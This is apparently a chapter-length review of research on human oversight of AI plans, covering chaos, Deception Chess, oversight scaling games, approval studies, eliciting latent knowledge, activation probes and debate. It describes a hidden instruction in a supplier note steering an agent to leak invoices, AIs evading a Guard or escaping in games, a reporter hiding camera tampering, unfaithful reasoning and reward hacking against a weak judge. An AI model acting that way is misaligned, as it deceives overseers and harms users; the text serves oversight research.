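Intelligence can't make up for the missing precision, even when the rule is simple and completely known. For example, a rule might double a number between 0 and 1, drop anything before the point, and repeat. In binary, each step deletes the first digit after the point and moves the others one place to the left. After 33 steps, someone who had measured only the first 33 digits knows nothing about where the number is between 0 and 1, because that depends on digits they didn't measure.

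Weather is the best-known practical case. According to Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, detailed simulations do worse after about ten days than historical averages for the same place. Sidik, in *AI meets its match*, reports Selz and Craig's finding that AI weather models fail to reproduce the butterfly effect, the rapid growth of tiny disturbances into large ones. If an overseer tested a plan in such a model, small errors might stay small, and the overseer could become much too confident.

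Chaos makes some frightening plans impossible. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) discusses a story in which an AI confined to a computer says something that slightly changes the tone of voice a listener uses with the next person they meet. This starts a chain of events that no human could follow and that ends with factories for tiny machines that can kill everyone. No intelligence could plan this, because at some point the outcome would depend on details too small to measure. Overseers therefore don't need to worry that an innocent remark is the first step of a long, exact plan like this.

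People do need to worry about harms that happen regardless of the details. Molina and Rowland predicted that chlorofluorocarbons would damage the ozone layer, even though nobody could have predicted the path of a single molecule through the atmosphere. Heninger and Johnson note that the statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable even when its exact course is not, although in some systems the statistics also change unpredictably. AI Impacts also argues that chaos in the brain may make people harder to manipulate, because an AI couldn't predict someone's exact response by simulating them, but advertisers and con artists already manipulate people without exact simulations.

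### Plans that react

People can be very good at things they can't predict. A commenter on *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* objected that unpredictable bounces don't prove a limit on how well anyone can play. Expert players catch the ball with the flippers, then aim it up a ramp that scores points and brings it back. A reader of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* similarly argued that intelligence includes steering events as well as forecasting them. This seems right, and it affects what a good plan looks like.

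Suppose the error doubles at every step, and the planner can measure and adjust the system to one part in 10¹⁰. If the planner does nothing, the system could be anywhere after 33 steps. If it measures and corrects every ten steps, the error grows only 1,024-fold between corrections, to about one part in 10 million. The planner can keep this up indefinitely, but it can't predict even the first correction, because that depends on an error too small to measure at the start.

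A capable planner in a chaotic setting will therefore propose a rule for reacting to events. AI Impacts makes the same point about controlling the weather, which would require new adjustments every day. A reviewer can learn from the rule how often the planner will make corrections and how large they can be, but not the direction of any correction.

An epidemic is also hard to forecast in detail, though it may not be chaotic in the strict sense. Suppose an AI proposes a 30-week vaccination campaign that sends each week's doses to whichever of 20 districts has the fastest-growing outbreak. There are about 10³⁹ possible sequences of deliveries. Neither the overseers nor the AI can know in advance which one will occur, because it depends on infections that haven't happened yet. This differs from Vingean uncertainty, in which the more capable agent can work out a move that people can't predict.

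The overseers can still check anything that holds for every sequence. For example, they can check that the campaign ends after 30 weeks and that no district receives more than one week's supply at a time. They might also notice that a district with slow record-keeping could miss out repeatedly, because its outbreaks would show up late in the figures. They can work this out because the rule is one sentence long. If the rule were a neural network with billions of numbers, they could read every number and still not know how it would treat that district. If the rule were to do whatever the AI thought best each week, they would have almost nothing to review.

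## How well do people judge plans made by someone more capable?

Theorems can't show how often bad advice fools people in practice. In 2023, members of LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk, tried to find out by playing chess. A weak player faced a computer while three stronger players discussed the moves with him in a group chat. One adviser wanted him to win, and the other two secretly wanted him to lose. He knew some of the advice was dishonest, but not whose.

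*Deception Chess*, the organiser's account of the first game, explains that the opponent should have been strong enough to always beat the player but weak enough to always lose to the advisers. The volunteers were too close in strength for that. The player was at very roughly 800 to 900 on the US Chess Federation's rating scale, and the advisers were at 1500 to 1600. The organiser, who was also the honest adviser, chose a program with an estimated rating of 1200 to 1300 as the opponent.

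The player won, but when he had to name the honest adviser afterwards, he put 70 per cent on one of the liars. He had mostly judged the moves rather than the advisers. He asked whether each suggestion would leave him better off than the alternatives, treated agreement among all three advisers as a strong signal, and avoided anything that looked risky. He found judging suggestions much easier than thinking of moves himself, and the advisers often suggested good moves he would not have considered. This fits Christiano's claim that checking is easier than inventing.

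But the player was also lucky. At move 21 the honest adviser wanted to put the queen on d5. One of the liars also thought this was the best move, so he invented a worry that the queen might get trapped there and hinted that the honest adviser was plotting. The player chose a quieter move. Computer analysis later showed that the queen could have been trapped, so the liar had saved the player from a possibly losing blunder and earned his trust. The same liar had planned to give good advice for most of the game and betray the player near the end, but the computer opponent's position collapsed first. He thought another 15 moves would probably have given him enough time.

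Late in the game, the honest adviser recommended a sacrifice that he thought won easily, but the others took it for a trick. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (2020), an earlier proposal for such experiments, had anticipated this problem. The best move can look weak to a human, and a hostile adviser can say anything that a friendly one can. A friendly adviser may therefore have to suggest good moves that also look good. If so, people on guard against deception will miss some of the best advice.

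The second game had a wider gap in skill. The player was new to chess, and his advisers all had ratings of about 1900 on Chess.com. He could follow only a move or two ahead, so the advisers argued from general principles, and the honest one found it harder to justify his suggestions. Short of time, the player captured a rook on a liar's advice while the honest adviser protested that this was a horrible blunder. The opponent took his queen and soon won, whereas the first player had won his game despite trusting a liar. The second player said afterwards that he was sure the adviser who suggested the capture had been lying, though he may have become sure only once he had lost his queen.

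The organiser never held a third game. Even if the two games count as the same experiment, one win and one loss are compatible with almost any success rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 1 to 99 per cent. Nobody played comparison games in which the same player had no advisers, or only honest ones, so it isn't clear how much the lying mattered. The second player also misunderstood the notation and made at least one move that nobody had suggested.

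The closest later experiment is much larger but has no human players. *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters* (Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester, 2026) had four copies of an AI model discuss each move and vote, with 20 games in every setting. The group typically finished about two pawns ahead when all four were honest, and nearly three pawns behind when one was a skilled deceiver. Replacing the deceiver with a weak but honest player did much less damage, so most of the harm came from the deception. Warning the group that it might contain a liar helped greatly when there was one, but made play worse when there wasn't. The four were equally capable, though, so these games test lying without a gap in skill.

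### Widening the gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how the capability gap between a supervisor and the AI system it supervises affects oversight. Scalable oversight means methods for supervising AI systems more capable than the supervisor. The researchers had language models play games in which a "Guard" tried to stop a "Houdini" from evading oversight, and they paired weaker and stronger models in both roles.

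They used the results to give every model an Elo rating, the kind chess players have, for each role. If the Guard's rating in a game is *G* and the Houdini's is *H*, the Guard's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400))

The Guard wins half the time when the ratings are equal, 24 per cent of the time when it is 200 points behind, 9 per cent when it is 400 behind, and 1 per cent when it is 800 behind.

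A model with more general ability isn't always better at a particular game. Below some level of general ability, a model can't play the game at all, and above some higher level, more ability stops helping, as in tic-tac-toe. Engels and colleagues assumed that between these two levels, skill at the game rises in a straight line with general ability, with a different slope for each role. They measured general ability by ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer.

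They then used the fitted lines to estimate how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 points above the first overseer in general ability. The estimates allow for intermediate overseers, where a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next, with whatever number of steps gives the best chance of success.

| Game | What the Guard has to do | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
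|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Work out which of six players is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is defending the right answer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a hidden malfunction in a computer program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company | 9.4% |

A judge guessing at random in Debate would be right 50 per cent of the time, so its figure is less impressive than it looks beside the others. Success rates generally fall further as the capability gap grows.

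Successful oversight depends on how much each side gains from extra ability, as well as on the gap between them. In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, extra ability helped the Guard more than the Houdini. In Backdoor Code it helped the Houdini more, because more capable models were more likely to write a malfunction that worked at all, not because they hid it better. When extra ability favours the Guard, this helps an AI overseer that improves along with the systems it checks. It helps human overseers less, because they improve slowly if at all.

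These percentages are rough. The researchers point out that humans could often spot the backdoors easily. In Wargames, a third model determined what happened, and it put the same invented scientist, Dr Anya Sharma, into 12 per cent of the stories, so the results may partly reflect that model's storytelling habits. The experiments are decent evidence that a wide capability gap makes oversight much harder, but they can't show how well a human would do across the same gap.

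### Approving a plan that looks fine

In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), an AI assistant wrote numbered steps for six everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill or booking a flight, and then carried them out in a simulation. All 248 participants had to say whether they trusted each plan to produce the right result. They were split into four groups: one could edit the plans in advance, one could approve or correct each action during execution, one could do both, and one could do neither.

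Three of the six plans were flawed. In one task the user wanted two currency transactions, and the plan put both into a single step. The assistant could take only one action per step, so it would leave out one of the transactions. Participants had learned about this limit in a tutorial.

Between 75 and 97 per cent of each group judged the plan correctly when the original plan was sound, but only 3 to 27 per cent did when it was flawed. Overall, people were right about half the time, as they would have been if they had trusted every original plan without reading it.

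Editing the plans did not help much. It slightly improved the currency plan, and the share of participants who ended up with the right transactions rose from zero to between 10 and 13 per cent. But participants also edited the three perfect plans and made them worse, so average quality fell a little. Approving actions during execution worked better in one task, a trip to Japan, where the plan was sound but the assistant often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Checking each action raised the success rate from about 5 per cent to about 22 per cent, so most participants still missed the problem. Taking part in both stages was also more demanding, and those who took part in either felt less confident about that stage. One participant found the planning hard and wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)".

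The assistant ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a model that was already old by 2025 and was no better than people at such tasks. Any participant could have booked the flight or set the alarm without it. Unlike the householder with the air conditioner, participants had been told everything the plans relied on. Gaole He and colleagues suspect that the plans seemed trustworthy because they were laid out clearly and logically. A superhuman planner's proposals would presumably look at least as tidy, so overseers would be prone to the same misplaced trust, and they also wouldn't understand why the plans work.

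People might be more careful with their own money than in a simulation that paid a bonus of five pence for each good plan. The flaw in the currency plan was also partly a matter of format, and a real assistant might have handled it. Both are reasons to expect somewhat better results outside the laboratory, but the participants would have to improve a great deal to be reliable.

### One action at a time

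Many AI agents, programs that use tools such as email and files on someone's behalf, ask permission before each important action. This divides a plan into small pieces, and as with Armstrong's list of errands, the danger may not be visible in any one of them. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to check some invoices and send an auditor only the totals. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the full invoices into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The request looks fine because the auditor is an approved recipient and the file has an ordinary name.

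The researchers asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Each person used one of four displays.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
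| The same facts, with their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The full log helps reviewers, but those who had it took more than twice as long as those with the short description and reported a much heavier workload. Stating the combined effect seems to help further, but with only 20 people per display, the difference could be due to chance. It made no difference when the harm depended on a chain of several earlier steps, and reviewers approved 7 of 30 such requests with either display.

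The last display also relies on a tool that can work out the combined effect. Hossain and colleagues used a program that tracks where each file came from, and in a separate test it detected 89 per cent of violations. The program can do this because whether a file contains the full invoices is a fact about the computer. No such program exists for the effects of a vaccination campaign.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people who didn't work in software supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading the user's bank transactions, buying a $25 airport lounge pass and announcing publicly that the user was travelling. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 per cent of the seven. That figure understates how well they did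 a little, because one of the seven was a fairly harmless phone call to check a flight, which nearly everybody allowed. Without the call, they blocked about 68 per cent. They spent an average of 142 seconds on the whole day, or about eight seconds per action.

Another group first set standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. This group did worse and blocked only about 40 per cent. They chose "ask" for 81 per cent of the rules, which postponed the decision, and when the agent asked, they approved two thirds of the unrequested actions. Perhaps the rules made them feel protected, but Yan's experiment doesn't establish why they did worse. Participants felt well in control under every arrangement, including the one that protected them least.

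Other experiments have found the same gap between people's confidence and their performance. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) recorded the gaze and pulse of 36 people as they worked with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly failed a test, and sometimes contained a defect that the tests didn't catch. People readily noticed the visible failures, but they often missed the silent defects while remaining highly confident, because they ran generic checks that couldn't reveal the problem or misread the evidence when they had it.

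In *Are You Sure?* (2026), Li, Dai and colleagues gave 303 people realistic tasks, such as choosing whom to hire, with help from an agent that an attacker had compromised. Only 8.6 per cent noticed anything wrong, although 75.3 per cent were confident they could recognise the risks of AI. Specialists did worse than others in some scenarios. Unlike the chess players, who knew that somebody was lying to them, these participants had no particular reason to suspect deception, so an overseer whose job is to look for danger should notice problems more often than they did.

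### What happens to reviewers over time

Most of these experiments lasted less than an hour, and real overseers would have to keep paying attention for months. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and people's files. User review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 cases the agent's actions were approved automatically, a setting that some users choose to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command without making clear what it would do. Reports of problems don't show how often automatic approval works out well, but they show that people who are supposed to review an agent's actions may stop doing so.

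In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software workers said that how closely they watch an agent depends on how risky the task feels, how much they trust the agent, and how much time and energy they have. This is a sensible way to divide their attention if dangerous tasks feel dangerous, but it fails when a plan is dangerous for a reason nobody thought of, as with the refrigerator coolant.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that overseeing AI makes people worse at overseeing it. As the system does more of the work, overseers get less practice and lose the skill they need to spot mistakes. The paper cites evidence that experienced developers treat an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. The mechanism is plausible, but much of the evidence comes from other kinds of automation,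 so it is uncertain how quickly people overseeing AI agents lose skill.

There is much less evidence about long plans. The 17 developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), 12 of whom worked for the same company, gave their agents fairly small tasks. That made the work easy to check afterwards, so the developers had little need to foresee what the agents would do.

### Predicting the results of experiments

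Reviewers' tiredness and hurry could, in principle, be fixed. Researchers trying to predict an experiment's result are a better test of foresight under good conditions, because they know the field and nobody is trying to fool them. The experiment is a plan with every step written down, and the researchers must predict what will happen when somebody carries it out.

The newest results are discouraging. For *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), three or four researchers, always including the person conducting the experiment, tried to predict the main findings of each of six experiments before anyone ran them. Ten of the most capable AI models made predictions too. Both the people and the models were often wrong. Six experiments are too few to compare the people with the models precisely, but they show that someone can understand every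 step of a plan, and even carry it out, without knowing how it will end. Researchers tend to run experiments whose results they don't already know, though, so most plans should be easier to predict than these.

*SciPredict* (2026), which covers the natural sciences, is more encouraging for overseers. Some AI models were slightly more accurate overall than the human experts, but the experts were much better at judging when they could predict a result. They were right about 80 per cent of the time on questions they considered predictable from established principles, and about 5 per cent of the time on questions they thought only an experiment could answer.

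Overseers need this ability to reject plans they don't understand, and it could be more useful to them than a few extra points of accuracy. The people who missed silent defects in code lacked it, or at least didn't use it. One difference is that the scientists had to state how predictable each result was, and overseers could do the same for every plan. This may work less well when the planner knows more than they do, because a result that depends on a principle they don't know can look predictable when it isn't.

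AI forecasts of experiments are still hard to interpret. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) found that leading models such as OpenAI's o3 did no better than guessing at predicting which AI research ideas would work. *TasteVal* (2026) tests newer models on 1,173 experiments, each part of a series in which researchers or models tried to improve a score. One of the two simple rules it compares them with predicts that each experiment will match the best score so far. This rule's average error is only 0.56 times the typical change from one experiment to the next, so a forecaster can look quite accurate by assuming that little will change. An overseer who assumed the same about every plan would also usually be right, but would miss the plans that have large effects.

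### A thousand approvals

Even good reviewers will eventually approve a dangerous plan. Suppose again that 1 per cent of an AI's plans are dangerous and that reviewers catch 90 per cent of these, which is better than the average in any of the approval experiments. This time, suppose they wrongly reject only 10 per cent of the safe plans, instead of half.

Out of 10,000 plans, they approve 10 dangerous ones and 8,910 safe ones. The share of approved plans that are dangerous is therefore

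10 / (10 + 8,910) ≈ 0.11 per cent

This is about a ninth of the original 1 per cent, so the review is well worth having. But if the reviewers approve 1,000 plans, and each approval carries this risk independently, the chance that at least one is dangerous is

1 − (1 − 0.00112)^1000 ≈ 67 per cent

With the error rates from the best display in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, the chance would be about 94 per cent. To bring it below 1 per cent, the reviewers would have to catch more than 99.9 per cent of dangerous plans while approving 90 per cent of safe ones.

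The reviewers would also raise many false alarms. In the original example they reject 1,080 plans, of which 990 are safe, so there are 11 false alarms for every dangerous plan they catch. The people waiting for those plans would have good reason to complain, and the reviewers might become less vigilant.

The 1 per cent figure is invented. If only one plan in 10,000 were dangerous, the chance of approving at least one dangerous plan among 1,000 would fall to about 1 per cent. But reviewers might not still catch 90 per cent of dangerous plans if they were that rare. Psychologists have found that people searching for something, such as a weapon in an X-ray image of a bag, miss it more often when it is rare. Half of the requests in Hossain and colleagues' experiment were unsafe, which would help reviewers stay alert.

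The calculation also assumes that all dangerous plans are equally easy to catch. An AI that wanted to get a dangerous plan approved would choose one of the 10 per cent that reviewers miss, and an AI trained on human approval might drift towards such plans without intending to. The reviewers' record on ordinary plans would then be a poor guide to their chance of catching the next dangerous one.

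## Can other AI systems tell people what a plan will do?

People miss dangers in a plan partly because they have to work out its effects themselves. An AI that picked the plan for its effects must already have predicted some of them, and a second AI of similar ability could predict them by reading the plan. Either could tell the overseers what will happen. The householder with the sketch of an air conditioner wouldn't need to know any physics if he could ask whether the machine would cool the house or hurt anyone, and could trust the answers.

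An AI that compares plans by their expected results must contain some model of the world, and overseers would like to know what is in it. Not all planners work this way, though. Thompson's genetic algorithm made no predictions, and no AI can forecast the details of a chaotic system.

### The guarded diamond

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), illustrates the problem with an imaginary AI that protects a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part of the AI, the predictor, takes what a camera in the vault has recorded so far and a possible sequence of actions, and produces the video that the camera would record if the AI carried out those actions. Most of the sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so people judge the predicted videos instead. The AI searches for a sequence whose video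 they would like.

Here people review the plan in advance, but they see only what will appear on camera. If one plan stops a thief at the door and another lets the thief take the diamond but feeds the camera a picture of it on its pedestal, the two videos look the same. Extra cameras make the trick harder, but the owners are then competing with their own security system, which keeps searching for plans that produce a good picture.

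The predictor must somehow register the theft in the second plan, because otherwise it couldn't forecast that the camera will keep showing a diamond that has left the building. Researchers use the term "latent knowledge" for what a system represents internally but does not report. To extract this knowledge, engineers could add a second output, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions in ordinary language. The owners could ask it a simple factual question, such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" If it answered honestly, they could reject the second plan without understanding how it fools the camera.

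Engineers would have to train the reporter on cases that people can grade. They could let a weak AI run the vault, so that any tampering was obvious, and reward the reporter for correct answers. Two kinds of reporter, which ARC calls the direct translator and the human simulator, would do equally well in this training. The direct translator finds where the diamond is in the predictor's internal model and reports that. The human simulator works out what a person would believe after seeing the actions and the video, and gives that answer.

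| What the plan does | Direct translator's answer to "Is the diamond in the room?" | Human simulator's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Stops the thief at the door | Yes | Yes |
| Lets the thief take the diamond in full view | No | No |
| Lets the thief take it and tampers with the camera clumsily | No | No |
| Lets the thief take it and tampers in a way people can't detect | No | Yes |

The training can include only the first three kinds of case, because nobody can grade the last, so it could produce either reporter. If the graders make mistakes that follow a pattern, the human simulator has an advantage. Suppose they mark 10 answers in 1,000 wrongly, always in the same kind of case. The human simulator can score 1,000 by predicting what the graders believe, while an honest reporter scores 990.

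Christiano and colleagues looked for better training data. A trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool the other people watching, and then supply the true answers. Training on these answers would penalise a reporter that copies a casual observer's beliefs, but not one that works out what a person could conclude after checking for every trick that people know. Such a reporter would still miss tampering that relied on undiscovered physics, as the air conditioner did. AI assistants might teach people the missing physics first, but an AI that explains such things could cost far more to train than one that only predicts. For example, a program that predicts how a protein folds may be much cheaper to train than one that can explain why it folds that way.

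The Alignment Research Center (ARC) also ran a competition for ideas on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). Its *ELK prize results* describe a strategy based on pairs of imaginary worlds. The camera's view is identical in both, but the diamond is safe in one and stolen in the other. A human simulator has to give the same answers in both worlds, so engineers could reward reporters whose answers differ. However, a reporter could also earn the reward by responding to a difference between the worlds that has nothing to do with the diamond.

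In December 2021, Christiano and colleagues hoped for significant progress within a year, but nobody has a general solution yet. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, June 2026) proves two theorems about why the problem is hard. Both concern an evaluator who grades a system's answers, and systems that get the highest possible score under any conditions. If the evaluator makes mistakes that a system can learn to predict, every such system gives the answers the evaluator believes, including the wrong ones. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, the training may still produce a system that gives the answers the evaluator believes.

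The second theorem applies to training that scores a system only on its behaviour and does not favour any system over another with the same score. Real training methods do favour some systems, because they reach some solutions more easily than others. If honest translation were the simpler solution, training might usually find it. Nobody knows whether it is simpler than predicting what people would write, which language models are already trained extensively to do. The theorem shows that this kind of training cannot guarantee honesty, but not how often it would fail. It also does not rule out methods that use more than behaviour to score a system.

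### Reading the system's internals

A neural network calculates its answer in several stages, and researchers can record the numbers at each stage, called activations. Schut and colleagues used AlphaZero's activations to find chess ideas that were new to grandmasters. A simpler tool is a linear probe, a formula that multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results to give a verdict such as "true" or "false". *Split Personality Training* (2026) cites experiments in which probes recovered correct answers from language models' activations even when the models' written answers were wrong.

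This is good evidence that latent knowledge exists and that people can sometimes extract it. But the experimenters knew the correct answers, so they could tell that the probe was working. A probe trained on cases people can grade might have found the activations that represent what a person would believe instead of the model's latent knowledge. As with the two reporters, the difference would appear only in cases that people can't grade.

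Activation oracles are more flexible. They are language models trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) found that they could answer kinds of questions they were not trained on, and that they matched or beat the best existing methods on tests of auditing models.

Later work has found faults in the oracles themselves. According to *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026), an oracle's stated confidence is a poor guide to whether it is right. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) used models that had been given a secret word to hide. Further training on these models' activations could leave an oracle with blind spots for particular concepts, even though one would expect it to make the oracle better at finding secrets. An overseer who asked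 about one of those concepts might take the oracle's failure to find anything as evidence that there was nothing to find.

Many AI systems also write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text is much easier to read than activations. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints to test questions and examined cases where a model had clearly used the hint. In these cases, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25 per cent of the time, and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 did so 39 per cent of the time. Both models are old now, but the lesson for overseers is probably still sound. They should stop a plan if the written reasoning mentions disabling the camera, but the lack of any mention is only weak evidence that the plan won't disable it.

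Yudkowsky's 2022 list warns that if engineers use such tools in training to penalise unwanted thoughts, they select partly for fewer of those thoughts and partly for thoughts the tools can't detect. Christiano has replied that researchers can measure how much this happens in weaker systems before anything depends on the result. They can also use the tools only for inspection, though they will be tempted to keep adjusting the system until the tools detect nothing.

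### Setting one system against another

Overseers could also rely on a second AI that gains from exposing the first. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training AI systems on the following game:

1. Two equally capable systems, Alice and Bob, see a question, and each gives an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements.
3. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which of them gave the most true and useful information.
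4. Each system tries to win, and one can win only if the other loses.

In their example, Alice and Bob debate where a traveller should go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't need to have thought about passports, because each side has a reason to raise whatever would defeat the other. Alice and Bob also leave out most of what they could say about Alaska and Bali, and pursue only the line of argument on which the choice depends.

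If an ordinary checker reports that a plan is safe, overseers have no evidence beyond the report itself. Debate can give them more evidence, because Bob is rewarded for finding a danger in Alice's plan. If he is as capable as Alice and still can't name one, this is evidence that the plan has no danger that a system of their ability could find.

A weak judge can sometimes settle a very long argument this way. Suppose a simulation of a vaccination campaign covers 1,024 days, and Alice claims that it ends with 500 doses in stock. Bob disagrees, so Alice must state the stock on day 512. If her final figure is wrong, either her figure for day 512 is also wrong or the second half of the simulation doesn't lead from that figure to 500. Bob picks the half he disputes, and Alice states the figure for the middle of that half. After ten rounds they disagree about a single day, and the judge only has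 to check that day's arithmetic. A simulation of about a million days would need 20 rounds.

A fast judge who sees evidence for only one side can settle the questions in NP, where a "yes" is quick to check. Irving and colleagues observe that with perfect play on both sides, debate lets the same judge settle every question in PSPACE, the class of questions that a computer can answer with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Many of these, such as who wins a game of Go of limited length, seem to require checking an astronomical number of cases.

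The judge also has to read surprisingly little. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, analyse a version in which Alice writes out every step of a calculation and Bob points to one step that he says is wrong. The judge looks up only that step and the two values that go into it. For a calculation made of *s* elementary logical steps, the judge has to read at most

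log₂(*s*) + 3

bits, where a bit is a single 0 or 1. For a billion steps, this is about 33 bits. Most of them are just Bob's directions to the place he disputes.

Irving and colleagues tried the idea on a program that recognises handwritten digits but was given only six pixels of each image. On its own, the program identified 59.4 per cent of the digits correctly. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing which pixels to reveal, the honest debater won for 88.9 per cent of the images. The liar had to commit to one wrong digit in advance, and did much better without that rule.

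### What the theory assumes

Debate works only if it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues present this as a claim for experiments to test, and the theorems support it only under generous assumptions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' result, for example, gives both debaters unlimited computing power. In the original theory, the honest debater might need to simulate an AI for exponentially many steps. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, presents a version in which the debater arguing for the right answer can expect to do better even with limited computing time.

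Another problem for limited debaters is that a liar may build an argument whose flaw neither side can locate. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) illustrates this with prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is actually the product of two large primes. She divides the possible factors into 1,000 ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. Bob can tell that the number isn't prime, because quick tests show this without finding a factor. But only one of Alice's 1,000 claims is false, and he can't tell which. If he could keep picking out the false claim as Alice divided the ranges further, he would end up with the factor, which no published method can find in a reasonable time.

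A judge could run the quick test here, but there may be no such test for other subjects. The paper's remedy is to have Bob estimate the probability that each claim is true instead of naming the false one. He can give each of the 1,000 claims a probability of 99.9 per cent without contradicting his view that one of them is wrong.

Even a perfect debate has to end in a claim the judge can check. Two strangers arguing about the air conditioner could narrow their dispute to whether a gas cools when it expands. The householder couldn't settle that by reasoning, though an experiment might. Irving and colleagues make the same point about a coin toss, which nobody can usefully debate if the judge never sees the result. Debates about a vaccination campaign might often narrow to a claim about how people will behave, which a judge can't check by reading the transcript.

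They also worry that a debate follows only one line of argument, while some conclusions rest on many weak pieces of evidence, and that some arguments use concepts the judge doesn't have. Most arguments about the world aren't formal enough for a judge to check the steps mechanically without understanding their terms, as Lean's kernel does. Christiano, who helped to invent debate, later concluded that it would not by itself reveal latent knowledge, even if it overcame every other difficulty. Debaters can pass on only what they can put into an argument, and the predictor may have learned things about the vault that no debater practical to build could explain.

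### Debates with real judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent experiment with human judges, and the results are mildly encouraging. The researchers recruited 507 people to judge statements about unfamiliar topics such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each person chose between a true statement and a false one, read an exchange, and chose again. About half started with a mistaken general belief about the topic. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, one assigned to each statement.

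Debate raised the share of correct choices from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. Another group questioned a single AI adviser that was assigned to argue for one statement, whether or not it was true. That group's share of correct choices fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a change small enough to be due to chance.

The improvement is real, but the final accuracy is poor. Of 92 people, 53 (57.6 per cent) were right, which isn't clearly better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. In Engels and colleagues' debate game, too, the weaker overseer was estimated to do barely better than guessing. Carro and colleagues got somewhat better results by combining several people's answers by majority vote, which raised accuracy from 43.1 to 62.5 per cent. Letting people discuss the debate with one another didn't improve accuracy further. People who were at least 85 per cent confident after reading a debate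 were right three quarters of the time, but only about 28 per cent of the judgments were that confident.

Weaker AI systems did not reliably benefit as judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, though that drop could be due to chance, and Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. This matters because developers would probably leave most debates to AI judges, since people don't have time to judge them all.

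Debate may be more useful for training AI systems than for helping with a single decision. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google model to solve hard mathematics problems using only the verdicts of a weaker model, the judge. Without a critic, the model's rewards kept rising while its answers got worse, because it had learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. In the debate version, the same model also learned to write critiques of the solutions, which the judge read before deciding. Accuracy then peaked at 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent without a critic, and stayed near its peak as training continued. Training with the correct answers instead of the judge's verdicts reached 77.3 per cent.

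The gain in peak accuracy is small, but the stability matters because developers without the correct answers wouldn't know when to stop training. Kenton and colleagues had to adjust the game to get this stability. In early trials the critic won almost every time by writing at great length, because long critiques swayed the judge. Limiting critiques to between 50 and 150 words fixed this, but it also prevented the critic from explaining complicated objections. Kenton and colleagues think critics will probably learn to exploit the judge unless somebody restricts them. The researchers could see this happening because they had the correct answers to compare with, which people overseeing a plan for an epidemic would not have.

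### One written critique

A full debate may be unnecessary. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a strong model proposed solutions to programming problems and visual puzzles, a second copy of it could agree or disagree, and a weaker model judged whether each solution was right. A single critique gave almost all the benefit of debate, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference.

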